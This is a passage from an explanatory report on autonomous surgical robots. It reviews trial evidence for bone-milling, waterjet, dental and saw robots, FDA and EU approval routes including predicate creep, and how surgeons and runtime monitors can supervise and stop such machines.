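A year may also be too short to show whether a well-aligned knee wears more slowly and lasts longer, as surgeons have long hoped. RACER-Knee's researchers plan to follow their patients for ten years. *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship* (2020) reports an older trial with longer follow-up, in which one surgeon treated 1,406 patients randomly assigned to robotic or conventional surgery. The robot was probably ROBODOC, which was in use in South Korea at the time. Researchers examined 674 patients in each group after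 an average of 13 years. At 15 years, 98% of the implants in each group had survived without loosening or replacement.

This trial is the strongest evidence that a bone-milling robot does not make knee implants last longer, but the robot hardly improved alignment. In *Erratum*, a correction to the original article, Kim, Yoon and Park (2021) clarify that the robot made no difference to how many legs were more than three degrees out of line. The trial therefore could not test whether avoiding such errors prolongs the life of an implant. Also, 98% of the conventional implants survived, which left little room for improvement.

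Some of the article's statistics can't be right either. One score of knee function averaged 83 with the robot and 85 without it, and patients' scores typically varied by six or seven points. In groups of this size, chance would very rarely produce a two-point gap, yet the published p-value is 0.992. The gap favours conventional surgery and is too small for a patient to notice, so the practical conclusion stands. But the article's statement that the groups did not differ deserves less trust than the size of the study suggests.

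Stulberg and Zadzilka, however, cite a randomised trial from Singapore by Liow's group, in which patients reported a slightly better quality of life two years after robotic surgery. They also acknowledge that in single-centre studies the robot reduced the number of badly aligned knees without an identifiable clinical benefit.

### TSolution One in the United States

The TSolution One trial, which ran from 2017 to 2018 without a control group, supported the robot's clearance for knee surgery in the United States. Surgeons looked for seven complications associated with conventional knee replacement, such as a torn ligament, a fracture or a damaged nerve, and found none in the 115 patients. That is encouraging for a team of beginners, but a complication that affects 2.5% of patients could, by chance, be absent from a group this small.

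The list also came from experience of surgery by hand. It did not include one harm that was definitely due to the robot, a metal pin left inside a patient's knee. The patient did not need another operation. Before the first operation in a trial of a new machine, researchers should use the machine's own failure modes to list the new ways it can hurt someone.

To measure precision, the researchers compared CT scans taken three months after surgery with the plan. The leg's overall alignment differed from the plan by 0.8 degrees on average. Stulberg and Zadzilka also write that every position the robot controlled was within 1.5 millimetres or 1.5 degrees of the plan, but this probably describes averages rather than individual knees. The slope of the shinbone cut, for example, differed from the plan by an average of 0.2 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the errors followed a bell curve,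 about a quarter of patients would have been more than 1.5 degrees off.

A figure for individual patients is more informative. Medical Dialogues reports that 11.2% of legs ended up badly aligned, compared with a published figure of 32% for conventional surgery. Some of this large difference could come from choosing easier patients, because the trial excluded people with severe deformity, extreme obesity or previous open surgery on the knee. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and Stulberg was a paid consultant for the company and held its stock or stock options. These problems don't make the measurements wrong, but the comparison with conventional surgery needs a randomised trial to support it.

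Patients' pain and function scores improved after the operation. These scores usually improve after any knee replacement, so without a control group the improvement can't be credited to the robot.

### AquaBeam against standard prostate surgery

A trial tested AquaBeam directly on outcomes that matter to patients. An enlarged prostate squeezes the urethra and makes it hard to urinate, which is why men have the operation. In the standard operation, transurethral resection (TURP), the surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and cuts tissue away with an electrically heated loop. TURP relieves symptoms well but often stops men from ejaculating. AquaBeam's makers therefore needed to show that its waterjet relieved symptoms about as well and caused fewer such problems, a goal that suits a non-inferiority trial.

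Gilling, Barber and colleagues published the main results of that trial, called WATER, in 2018. The researchers randomly assigned men with prostates of 30 to 80 millilitres to the waterjet or TURP in a 2:1 ratio. Of the 181 men treated, 116 had the waterjet and 65 had TURP. The surgeon knew which operation each man had, but the men and the staff who assessed them afterwards did not.

The main endpoint was the change after six months in a questionnaire about urinary symptoms, scored from 0 to 35. The waterjet could be up to 4.7 points worse than TURP and still count as non-inferior. Scores improved by 16.9 points after the waterjet and 15.1 after TURP. The waterjet easily met this standard, although the trial did not show that it was better.

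To compare safety, the researchers counted men who had a lasting minor complication or any more serious one in the first three months. These men made up 26% of the waterjet group and 42% of the TURP group. Much of the gap came from loss of ejaculation, which affected 10% of sexually active men after the waterjet and 36% after TURP. Because the endpoint combines very different harms, a reader who cares more about bleeding than ejaculation has to look at each separately.

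After five years, symptoms had improved by 15.1 points with the waterjet and 13.2 with TURP, again without a clear difference. Men who had the waterjet were about half as likely to need medicine or surgery for returning symptoms, though few in either group did.

Bleeding is the waterjet's main weakness because, unlike a heated loop, it doesn't seal blood vessels as it cuts. In WATER II, a later uncontrolled study of 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 millilitres, about one in ten needed a blood transfusion. Surgeons then began to seal bleeding points at the neck of the bladder after using the jet. In a subsequent series of about 2,000 procedures, fewer than 1% of men had a transfusion. This suggests that the change helped, but the patients and surgeons also differed from those in WATER II, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

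The bleeding also shows why researchers should evaluate the whole procedure. A patient could bleed even if the jet followed its plan perfectly, and the remedy was a step the surgeon did afterwards by hand. In WATER, surgeons also drew the boundaries for the waterjet, so the results apply to HYDROS only if surgeons using the HYDROS boundary-marking software produce boundaries that are just as good.

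### Robots that drill for dental implants

Dental implants are screws that hold artificial teeth, and placing one means drilling a hole in the jaw at a planned angle and depth. Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, divide the robots that do this by level of autonomy. With level-1 robots, the dentist holds the drill and the robot restricts its path. Level-2 robots drill the hole or place the implant on their own under supervision. With most level-2 robots, the dentist first moves the robot's arm into the patient's mouth, but Yakebot, a Chinese robot, can also move to the site on its own once someone has defined its path in and out.

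Dentists have treated thousands of patients with these robots and run dozens of clinical trials. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues call the accuracy in the combined results unprecedented. In such trials, researchers typically scan the jaw after surgery and measure how far the implant is from its planned position. The case for these robots so far rests on accuracy. As in knee surgery, accuracy is a surrogate outcome, and it doesn't establish that the implants last longer.

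The plan may also be a weak point. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues explain that many of the robots come with their own planning software, most of which can't design the artificial tooth in detail. Dentists who use it tend to place the implant where the bone is best, and may see only a generic cylinder on the screen instead of the actual implant. A robot could then put the screw within a fraction of a millimetre of its target, and the tooth could still be awkward to fit or clean. A good trial would assess the finished tooth and follow the implant for several years, preferably comparing the robot with the printed drill guides that dentists already use, which are also accurate.

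### An autonomous saw

Monogram's robot, the most autonomous knee robot now in a patient trial, uses a saw instead of a milling cutter. The trial began in July 2025, according to Zimmer Biomet, and MedTech Dive reports that the first operation was at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. The trial is to cover 102 knee replacements at several Indian sites, with three months of follow-up. Douglas Unis, Monogram's founder and chief medical officer, called the first operation flawless, but one success is very little evidence of how often the robot will fail.

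No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. A trial of this size and length is enough to answer only some questions. It should measure precision well. If alignment errors vary as much as they did with TSolution One, 102 knees would be enough to estimate the average error to within about a third of a degree. The trial would also show roughly how often surgeons have to take over. If they did so in 7% of operations, as with TSolution One, there would be about seven cases to study.

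A study that follows 102 patients for three months can detect common complications but not uncommon ones. A harm that affects one patient in a hundred has about a one-in-three chance of not occurring in any of the 102. Three months is long enough to notice an early infection or a nerve injury caused by the saw, but most patients are still recovering at that point, so their pain and function scores would be a poor guide to the final result. Three months is also far too short to judge how long the implant lasts. In the Korean trial, only about 2% of implants had failed after 15 years, which would be two knees out of 102.

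The trial seems to be at IDEAL's development or exploration stage, and 102 patients is a sensible number for either. It would be misleading only if someone presented good alignment at three months as proof that patients do better.

### Evidence on patients and evidence on precision

The table sets out what tests on people have established for each machine.

| Machine | Tests on people | Outcomes for patients | Precision |
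|---|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, hips | Several randomised trials | More dislocations in one trial; combined results too uncertain to show benefit or harm | Better, by amounts that probably don't matter |
| ROBODOC (probably), knees | Randomised trial with 13 years of follow-up | No useful difference in function or implant survival | Little or no better |
| TSolution One, knees | 115 patients, no control group | No listed complications; benefit over conventional surgery unknown | Good compared with published figures |
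| AquaBeam | Randomised trial with five years of follow-up | Symptoms about as good as after TURP, ejaculation better; bleeding needs attention | Not the aim of the trial |
| Dental-implant robots | Dozens of clinical trials | Longer implant survival not established | Very good |
| Autonomous saw | 102 operations planned | No results yet | No results yet |

AquaBeam is the only one of these machines with a randomised trial showing an advantage that patients would notice. The choice of endpoint may explain this more than the robot does. AquaBeam's developers had to ask men about their symptoms, because no measurement of the cavity would have convinced a urologist. Orthopaedic surgeons could easily measure an angle on an X-ray, and for years they used it in place of patients' own experience of the joint.

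All these machines use programmed autonomy to cut, saw or drill. No robot with learned autonomy seems to have operated on a patient in a published trial. SRT-H has operated only on organs outside the body, and the most advanced tests of robots with learned autonomy have been on live pigs and rabbits. Khanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that autonomy in soft-tissue surgery was in its infancy and had concentrated on basic skills such as suturing.

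Learned software already helps to locate the anatomy in operations on people, in HYDROS and in some dental systems that use AI to match the patient's mouth to the scan. A learned policy that chose its own movements would need to start at IDEAL's first stage, with very few patients and a surgeon ready to take over. The researchers would have to keep the model fixed between patients or report each retrained version separately, because otherwise the results would combine the performance of several robots.

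## Getting a machine cleared for sale

AquaBeam had been tested in a randomised trial when the FDA allowed its sale in the United States. The knee version of TSolution One had been tested in an uncontrolled study of 115 patients, and most surgical robots have reached the US market with no data from patients in their FDA files. Much of the difference comes from the legal route to market, because each route requires the manufacturer to prove something different.

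### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. All manufacturers must follow general controls, such as registering the product and labelling it honestly. Class II devices pose moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route.

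A new type of device automatically starts in class III. According to FDA's *Classification of the Fluid Jet System for Prostate Tissue Removal* (2018), the order that covers AquaBeam, this rule applies to any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, however small its risk. The manufacturer then needs premarket approval (PMA) unless the FDA moves the device to a lower class.

Most manufacturers of surgical robots avoid PMA by submitting a 510(k), in which they show that their device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. A manufacturer with no suitable predicate can make a De Novo request, which the FDA grants if special controls would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The device can then serve as a predicate, so a competitor with a similar machine needs only a 510(k).

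| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Bench and software tests, sometimes with data from patients |
| De Novo | No suitable predicate exists, and special controls can manage the risks | Enough to support the controls; for AquaBeam, this included animal tests and a randomised trial |
| PMA | The device itself is safe and effective | Clinical trials, as a rule |

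The FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves a PMA, though people often call all these devices "FDA approved". A cleared robot is about as safe and effective as its predicate, but clearance doesn't establish that the predicate was better for patients than surgery by hand. This is a large gap for bone mills, whose trials have found little or no benefit that patients would notice. The route can also affect whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer.

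### What the FDA has cleared

Manufacturers of surgical robots rarely took the harder routes to market. Of the 49 robots Lee and colleagues counted in FDA records from 2015 to 2023, 44 came through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical data in their files.

| Level of autonomy | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Robots with more autonomy were more likely to have been tested on patients. Six of the seven above level 1 had clinical data, compared with under a third of the rest. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred times, so the FDA or the manufacturers seem to have treated autonomy as a reason for more evidence. However, the count doesn't distinguish a randomised trial from a small study without a control group.

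The census covers only class II devices, so it excludes machines that went through premarket approval (PMA), such as excimer lasers. These lasers fire thousands of pulses without a surgeon's hand on the beam, much as TSolution One mills bone without a hand on the cutter, but only the lasers needed PMA. A device's class therefore hasn't matched how much it does by itself.

The 510(k) has remained the usual route since the census. The FDA cleared HYDROS, AquaBeam's successor, in August 2024 and Monogram's knee robot in March 2025. In June 2025 it cleared a version of TMINI, a hand-held knee tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Zimmer Biomet's ROSA Knee received a clearance in November 2025, and a version with ultrasound imaging received one in February 2026. The FDA cleared CUVIS-joint, made by the South Korean company Curexo, in March 2026.

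These are examples, not a new census, but none suggests that the FDA has changed course. Shahid and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2026, knew of no device at level 4 or 5 in clinical use. (That depends on whose scale one uses, since Gumbs and colleagues put bone mills at level 4.)

The FDA can also clear a device without new evidence. In June 2026 it cleared AquaBeam again, with a 2024 version as the predicate. Because the technology had not changed, the manufacturer relied on its existing tests. A reader cannot tell from the two-page public summary what had changed.

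### AquaBeam as a new type of device

AquaBeam's manufacturer, Procept BioRobotics, submitted its De Novo request in April 2017, and the FDA granted it that December. The FDA listed measures to reduce each risk it identified.

| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| Injury during the operation, including bleeding, pain, incontinence, perforation, sexual dysfunction and embolism | Tests on patients and animals, labelling, training |
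| Leaving target tissue behind or removing other tissue | The same, plus bench tests and software verification, validation and hazard analysis |
| Infection | Checks on sterilisation, cleaning for reuse and shelf life; labelling |
| Harmful reaction to the materials | Tests of biocompatibility |
| Electric shock or electromagnetic interference | Electrical and electromagnetic tests; labelling |

The FDA turned these measures into special controls for every waterjet of this type. The controls still applied in June 2026, according to *Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A manufacturer must record all adverse events in patients and measure how far urinary symptoms improve. It must show in animals that the jet removes the target tissue without injuring the tissue around it, and measure in bench tests how accurately and repeatably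 the jet hits its target. It must also train surgeons, including in how to override or stop the cutting.

None of the controls sets a numerical standard. A competitor has to measure its device's accuracy, but the order sets no minimum. It also has to test the device on patients, but it doesn't have to compare it with standard surgery, although AquaBeam's manufacturer did. This flexibility was sensible in 2017, when nobody had experience of similar machines, but it means the FDA's reviewers decide what performance is acceptable for each submission separately.

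Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary lists the evidence for the decision. In bench tests, engineers checked the nozzle's speed, stroke and sweep, and cut potatoes as a substitute for prostate tissue. The waterjet then treated eight beagles, with cuts averaging about a minute. None bled actively during or after the procedure, and the tissue beyond the cut was intact. The evidence also included the randomised trial against TURP.

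None of the eight dogs bled, but eight is too few to show how often men will bleed. Even if dogs and men bled equally easily, the result would be compatible with a bleeding rate of up to 31%, by the calculation used for SRT-H's eight gallbladders. The trial was much better evidence, but it enrolled only men with prostates of 30 to 80 grams. The FDA set no size limit in the indication, the statement of what a device is for. Researchers later found the high transfusion rate in men with larger prostates.

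The FDA concluded that AquaBeam raised no new safety concerns compared with other operations for the same condition. This is reasonable for the types of harm, since surgeons already knew about bleeding and incontinence after TURP, but it doesn't cover how the harms arise. In TURP the surgeon guides each stroke of the loop, whereas a misplaced boundary in AquaBeam's plan can send the jet through the wrong tissue until someone stops it.

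In the trial, cutting took about four minutes on average, so a surgeon has at most a few minutes to notice such a mistake. The special controls require the manufacturer to teach surgeons how to stop the jet, but don't require evidence that surgeons recognise a misplaced cut in time.

### TSolution One and its predicate

THINK Surgical took the 510(k) route for knee surgery with its TSolution One robot. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, a copy of the file from October 2019, names the predicate as TSolution One Model 210, THINK Surgical's own robot for hips.

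THINK compared the two machines feature by feature. Both used CT scans, the same planning workstation, a robot arm that followed the surgeon's plan, and a stop button that locked when pressed. The company argued that moving from hips to knees raised no new types of question about safety or effectiveness. It also said that Mako, a knee robot already on sale, had similar operating principles, although the surgeon moves Mako's tool.

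The robot passed all the bench, software and cadaver tests the company submitted. The public summary gives no figure for cutting accuracy, only a pass against the company's own requirements. A hospital can therefore tell that engineers verified the robot, but not how demanding those requirements were.

THINK also submitted the study of 115 patients, which is more than many 510(k) files contain. The study's main target was to halve the share of legs more than three degrees from the plan, from a published 32% after conventional surgery to 16%. The result was 13.0%, or 15 of the 115 legs. The lower figure of 11.2% leaves out eight patients, presumably those for whom surgeons had to do some or all of the robot's work. It is lower because three of those eight had legs more than three degrees off.

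The 13% result beats the target, but with 115 patients it is still quite uncertain. THINK claimed a high probability (0.958) only for a 37% reduction, which would leave about 20% of legs badly aligned. The study therefore gave good evidence of an improvement on the published figure, but weaker evidence that the robot had halved it.

None of the seven complications on the study's safety list occurred, which is strong evidence that their combined rate was below the expected 7.6%. But the list did not cover three serious events that the file also reports as related to the device or the procedure. In all three, a knee became stiff and doctors had to loosen it under anaesthetic.

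### Who controls a robot that cuts alone

The indication for TSolution One includes the phrase "under the direction of the surgeon". This wording matches the FDA's general description of surgical robots as devices that assist a surgeon, who directly and continuously controls the instruments. Lee and colleagues explain that, on this view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure.

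With a bone mill, the surgeon supervises the work but doesn't continuously control the cutter. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K150741*, TSolution One first received FDA clearance in 2015, in a category covering robots that carry out surgical movements "under user supervision".

Whether a surgeon is said to control the cutter or supervise it affects what a manufacturer has to test. If the surgeon controls it, evidence that the cutter follows commands is enough. If the surgeon supervises it, someone also has to show that the surgeon can see an error coming and has time to act. The FDA file records that HYDROS's manufacturer carried out usability tests, but surgeons can pass such a test by finding the right button, without showing that they know when to press it.

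### Predicate creep

In a 510(k), the manufacturer compares a robot with an earlier device, its predicate, which may itself have entered the market by comparison with something older. TSolution One has a long chain of such predicates. Predicate creep is the worry that many small differences along a chain like this add up to a machine that nobody has evaluated as a whole.

| Cleared | Robot | Compared with |
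|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | ROBODOC, for hips | Voyager/Tactile Guidance System, among the predicates |
| August 2014 | TCAT/TPLAN, for hips | ROBODOC, 2008 |
| September 2016 | TSolution One Cup1 | TSolution One with ACG+, February 2016 |
| March 2017 | TSolution One Model 210, for hips | TSolution One Cup1 |
| October 2019 | TSolution One, for knees | TSolution One Model 210 |

The FDA cleared ROBODOC in 2008. Innolitics' copy of the file shows that ROBODOC's manufacturer compared it with the Voyager/Tactile Guidance System. MAKO Surgical's *510(K) Summary* (2008) lists a version of the same system as a predicate for the company's own guidance arm. Both manufacturers therefore compared their devices with versions of one system, although ROBODOC mills alone and a surgeon moves MAKO's arm.

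All of these robots are also classed as stereotaxic instruments, a category older than the robots themselves. The regulation describes a stereotaxic instrument as a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain or another part of the nervous system. Such a frame holds a tool still at a chosen point, so a robot that mills bone has very little in common with it except accuracy.

The 2014 step was also larger than the word "equivalent" suggests. Innolitics' copy of that file lists a new robot arm, a new software architecture, a new way of registering the bone without pins, and about ten smaller changes. The manufacturer tested the changes on the bench and in simulated operations, without patients. These tests were probably enough to check cutting accuracy, since bone keeps its shape, but they could not have revealed the kind of harm found in the German hip trial, where the stems were well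 placed but the muscle beside them was torn.

According to Innolitics' *TSolution One Cup1 Surgical System*, the FDA cleared three more versions between 2014 and 2016. The FDA file for Model 210 shows that it was cleared in 2017, with Cup1 as its predicate. Each comparison covered only the changes since the previous version.

The chain also counts somewhat in the FDA's favour. When the robot was extended to a new joint in 2019, its file included data from patients, so a 510(k) can include clinical evidence. Small changes are often harmless, and repeating a large trial after every change of computer would be expensive and teach surgeons little.

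HYDROS is a harder case because the change affects a decision. Its jet cuts to the same maximum depth as AquaBeam's, 24.3 millimetres, and turns through the same angle. The FDA file also lists optional software that proposes the prostate's boundary and places landmarks, and a network connection that AquaBeam lacked. Another listed change is to the zone that protects the verumontanum, a small ridge where the ejaculatory ducts open. Surgeons could alter this zone's orientation in the cross-sectional view with AquaBeam, but they can't with HYDROS.

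The proposed boundary and landmarks and the fixed orientation of the zone each move a little of the planning from the surgeon to the software, though none of these changes makes HYDROS a different kind of machine. The file lists simulated operations and cadaver tests as part of the validation. These can check whether the software finds the boundary, if they include difficult prostates, but they wouldn't show how often a busy surgeon accepts a bad boundary.

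A manufacturer could show creep by comparing each new robot with both its immediate predicate and the last version that had good evidence from patients. For HYDROS, that earlier version would be the AquaBeam tested in the randomised trial. A reviewer could then see which findings still applied and which depended on a decision that the software has since taken over.

### The knee robot cleared in 2025

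The FDA cleared Monogram's mBôs knee system on 14 March 2025. Innolitics describes the system as a robot arm with a saw, an optical tracker, a foot pedal and protective stops. The system's predicate was Mako. The public summary mentions performance tests and validation studies but omits their detailed results, so an outsider can't judge how accurately the saw cuts.

The FDA cleared the semi-autonomous version of Monogram's robot, not the hands-free one on trial in India, Fierce Biotech reports. A surgeon who reads that the FDA has cleared "Monogram's robot" could easily assume that the clearance includes the autonomous saw.

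Monogram also planned to upgrade the cutting system in the months after clearance, according to ORTHOWORLD's *Monogram Technologies Gains 510k Clearance for mBôs TKA System*. Some changes need a new 510(k), and the manufacturer makes the first judgement about which ones do. The FDA can also agree to certain software changes in advance. A hospital should therefore ask which version the FDA reviewed and which version it would be buying.

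Monogram's new owner may not need PMA for the hands-free saw. It could propose the cleared mBôs as the predicate, since the saw and the planning would be much the same, or TSolution One, which already cuts bone without a surgeon's hand on the tool. The FDA might reject either comparison or ask for the results from India. If the FDA accepted one, the company could move the robot from surgeon-guided to autonomous cutting without having to show that the change benefits patients.

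### Rules in Europe and elsewhere

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer of a surgical robot compiles technical and clinical evidence. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, then assesses it. If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the robot and sell it throughout the EU. The EU has no counterpart to the 510(k) for surgical robots, but the manufacturer may use data from an equivalent device under strict conditions.

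Gumbs and colleagues object that this regulation assumes a device stays the same after certification, whereas a learning system may retrain itself or gradually get worse. The objection is strong for a robot that learns from each operation, but weak for bone mills and waterjets, which don't learn, and for a learned model that the manufacturer freezes before testing. Even a frozen model can do worse when the patients or cameras change, so the manufacturer has to keep checking it.

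The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) explains that the class depends on a system's purpose, not its appearance. A humanoid robot that only cleaned the room would generally not be high-risk, but the same robot would be if it handled sterile instruments during surgery. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device.

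Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect when it is going wrong, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures should fit the system's risk, setting and autonomy.

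These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. A manufacturer planning a launch should still check the date, since it could change again.

Article 14 doesn't apply to every autonomous machine. The Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules people have written. Software that only draws a boundary for HYDROS meets this definition, but a conventional bone mill that cuts on its own probably doesn't. Device law still covers the mill's safety, but the Act's explicit duty of oversight applies to the learned component, which isn't always the dangerous part.

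Great Britain has its own approval system but still accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. China generally puts robots that navigate or control surgical instruments in its highest risk class, while the United States puts most of them in its middle one.

### What "effective" oversight can mean

Read strictly, Article 14 might seem to require a person who can judge each of the system's actions. No surgeon could do that for a learned robot working at the speed of an excimer laser, so a regulator who took this reading would have to ban the robot however good its results were. The same reasoning would have led the regulator to object to the laser, which has served patients well.

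The requirement for effective oversight can just as easily be read very loosely. A manufacturer could fit a stop button, write "the surgeon supervises the procedure" in the manual and declare the oversight effective. But a surgeon who can't tell a good cut from a bad one has no reason to press the button until the damage is visible.

The article allows a better approach than either, because it requires that people be able to detect problems and intervene, but not that they do so one action at a time. A surgeon can check a boundary before cutting starts, confirm the registration, watch for a few defined signs of trouble, and measure the result. Testers can find out how well people do each of these things.

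Manufacturers could test surgeons' oversight by planting errors, as radiotherapy researchers have done with treatment plans. Surgeons would supervise simulated operations without knowing which ones contain a shifted registration or a misplaced boundary. If they catch 20 errors out of 20, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of errors like these. If they catch only 12, the manufacturer has learned that surgeons don't provide the oversight its manual describes. A notified body could ask for these results as a measure of how "effective" the oversight is.

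This works only where somebody can recognise the error before it is too late, which may be impossible if a robot chooses how much tissue to remove around a tumour. A hospital could withdraw a robot whose patients did badly on average, but that is oversight of the product and does not protect the patient on the table. The most natural way to comply with Article 14 for such a decision is to leave it to the surgeon until there is good evidence that the robot chooses better, and even then to limit how far the robot can depart from what the surgeon would accept.

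### Stricter approval for higher levels

Lee and colleagues discuss the possibility that the FDA will put future robots at autonomy levels 4 and 5 in class III, which would require premarket approval (PMA). The advantage is that manufacturers would have to prove the machine itself safe and effective rather than rely on a chain of predicates. The FDA would not need a new law to do this, because any new type of device starts in class III. It could decline to accept an older, less autonomous robot as a predicate, and refuse a De Novo request.

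The main objection to requiring PMA is that it takes more time and money than the other routes, which favours large companies over small ones. Specialties with few patients might get no robots, because sales would never repay the cost of approval. These are serious objections to requiring PMA for every robot, but they are less persuasive for a machine that plans and carries out an operation by itself, because a failure could injure many people before anyone noticed a pattern. Excimer lasers also became common despite going through PMA.

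A bigger difficulty is deciding which robots the rule covers. Competent groups grade the same bone mill at level 3 and level 4, and a manufacturer facing years of extra work would argue for 3. A rule based on level would also fail to account for how risk depends on the procedure. A better test would be whether the machine chooses irreversible actions that no surgeon has approved. SRT-H does this when it decides which tube to clip next, but AquaBeam does not.

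Lee and colleagues also suggest a milder reform, using levels of autonomy to help define substantial equivalence. A manufacturer would then have to supply clinical evidence for the difference before treating a robot that cuts alone as equivalent to one that a surgeon guides. This would address predicate creep directly and at lower cost. AquaBeam's De Novo order shows that the FDA can require tests on patients for a class II device, so it doesn't have to choose between PMA and bench tests alone.

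### Licensing a robot like a clinician

A more radical proposal is to license autonomous systems much as authorities license doctors. Gumbs and colleagues report that an article in the medical journal *JAMA* argued for licensing autonomous clinical AI and reassessing it continuously, instead of approving it once as a device. A licence could cover a few procedures at first and expand with experience. The authority could suspend it after poor results and require a new examination after a large software update.

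The idea responds to a legal problem raised by Lee and colleagues, who note that a robot making its own decisions might count as practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. Kernbach and colleagues propose similar stages for humanoid robots, but without a licence. The robots would pass laboratory tests and rehearsals without patients, then do low-risk jobs such as cleaning, and later hand over instruments. They would move to the next stage only after meeting safety thresholds set in advance.

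Testing a robot differs from examining a doctor in several ways. An examination tests only a few of a doctor's abilities, and examiners assume that someone who passes can also handle related cases. That assumption is unsafe for a robot that learned its skills through training. In the needle experiments, a policy succeeded 19 times out of 20 on a practice pad but never on pig tissue. For the same reason, a humanoid's good record at cleaning would be poor evidence that it could handle a blood vessel.

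A bad software version can also harm patients in every hospital that installs it, not just one surgeon's patients. Doctors have a strong reason to be careful, because losing a licence means losing a career, but a robot has no such reason. Gumbs and colleagues cite another article, in the *Journal of Robotic Surgery*, according to which judgement and responsibility remain irreducibly human. If so, a licence for the robot could obscure which company or surgeon is responsible for an injury.

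Examiners can test identical copies of a robot on the same thousand cases, including rare and dangerous ones, which they could never do with a surgeon. This makes the testing part of licensing attractive, and device regulators could adopt it without licensing robots as if they were surgeons. As conditions of approval, they could limit a device to named procedures, set dates for reassessment and require new tests after an update. A separate licensing body would be justified only if device regulators lacked the power or clinical expertise to do this.

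Developers of surgical robots that use machine learning are not yet ready for any of these routes. Of the applied studies that Shahid and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 3% reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation designed to meet regulators' requirements.

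## Designing supervision during the operation

Regulators and manufacturers rely on a surgeon to supervise any robot that cuts by itself, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will legally require effective oversight of some of these robots. A surgeon who can't judge each cut can still do several useful jobs.

| Job | What the surgeon must see | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | The implant's position on the CT model, or the outline of the cut on live ultrasound | Minutes, before any cutting |
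| Confirm that the machine has located the anatomy | Where the machine places known landmarks, compared with where they really are | Minutes at the start, then a pause whenever the patient may have moved |
| Watch for gross departures | The cutter and the soft tissue near it, or the growing cavity on ultrasound | Seconds |
| Stop the machine | An unmistakable sign of trouble, with the control under a hand or foot | About a second, plus the time the machine takes to halt |
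| Take over | What the machine has already cut, where its tools are and what remains to be done | Minutes if the patient is stable, seconds if an artery is bleeding |

People also configure the robot and position the patient correctly in relation to it, as *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) points out.

Surgeons approve the plan and check the registration before any cutting, when they have time to think and can correct a mistake without harming the patient. These checks can also reveal errors that surgeons would not see by watching the robot cut. If the registration is three millimetres off, every cut will look smooth but be in the wrong place. The surgeon can detect this by touching a few landmarks on the bone with a tracked pointer and checking whether the pointer appears at the same landmarks on the screen.

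A surgeon takes longer to stop the machine than the 200 to 250 milliseconds a person needs to react under good conditions. In a German experiment, surgical novices pressed a pedal whenever they heard a tone. They took about 0.6 seconds with nothing else to do and 1.1 seconds while drilling into an artificial skull, which is long enough for an excimer laser to fire 550 pulses. A surgeon who only supervises is less busy than the novices were while drilling, but a bad cut is much harder to notice than a tone.

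Taking over can be even harder, because the surgeon has to finish an operation the robot has started. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* summarises a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues of 22 knee replacements in which surgeons abandoned ROBODOC. They did so before the first incision in seven cases, before the robot touched the bone in five more, and after milling had begun in the other ten.

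Recovering from a fault can also be slow. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* covers 521 reports to the FDA about hip robots. Of these, 146 mentioned a delay, averaging 17.9 minutes, and 71 mentioned a switch to manual surgery. The reports don't show how often operations go wrong, because staff rarely report the ones that go well.

Nagy and Haidegger consider time the most important measure of a handover. When a machine has a problem, it should detect it, signal the surgeon to take over as early as possible, and then transfer control safely. If the surgeon requests control, the machine should yield it as quickly as is safe. They found that researchers rarely test either kind of handover in automated surgery.

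Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) write in *The robotic PIANO* that a technically capable function is still unsafe if people are unsure who may override it or recover from its failure. The operating team should therefore agree before the operation who can stop the robot, who takes control and who fetches the manual instruments.

### Monitors that react faster than a surgeon

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks the machine during operation and can limit or stop it. Engineers can combine several kinds, because each misses different errors.

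| Monitor | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | Stops the tool near a structure that someone has marked | A structure that is unmarked or marked in the wrong place |
| Force limit | Stops the tool when it meets unexpected resistance | Damage to soft tissue that hardly resists, such as a nerve |
| Speed limit | Gives people and other monitors more time to respond | A slow cut in the wrong place |
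| Repeated position check | Pauses the machine when the patient no longer matches the plan | Movement between checks, or an error present from the start |
| Uncertainty threshold | Pauses the machine and calls the surgeon when the software's confidence drops | Confident mistakes |
| Independent second sensor | Stops the machine when two measurements disagree | Errors that affect both sensors |

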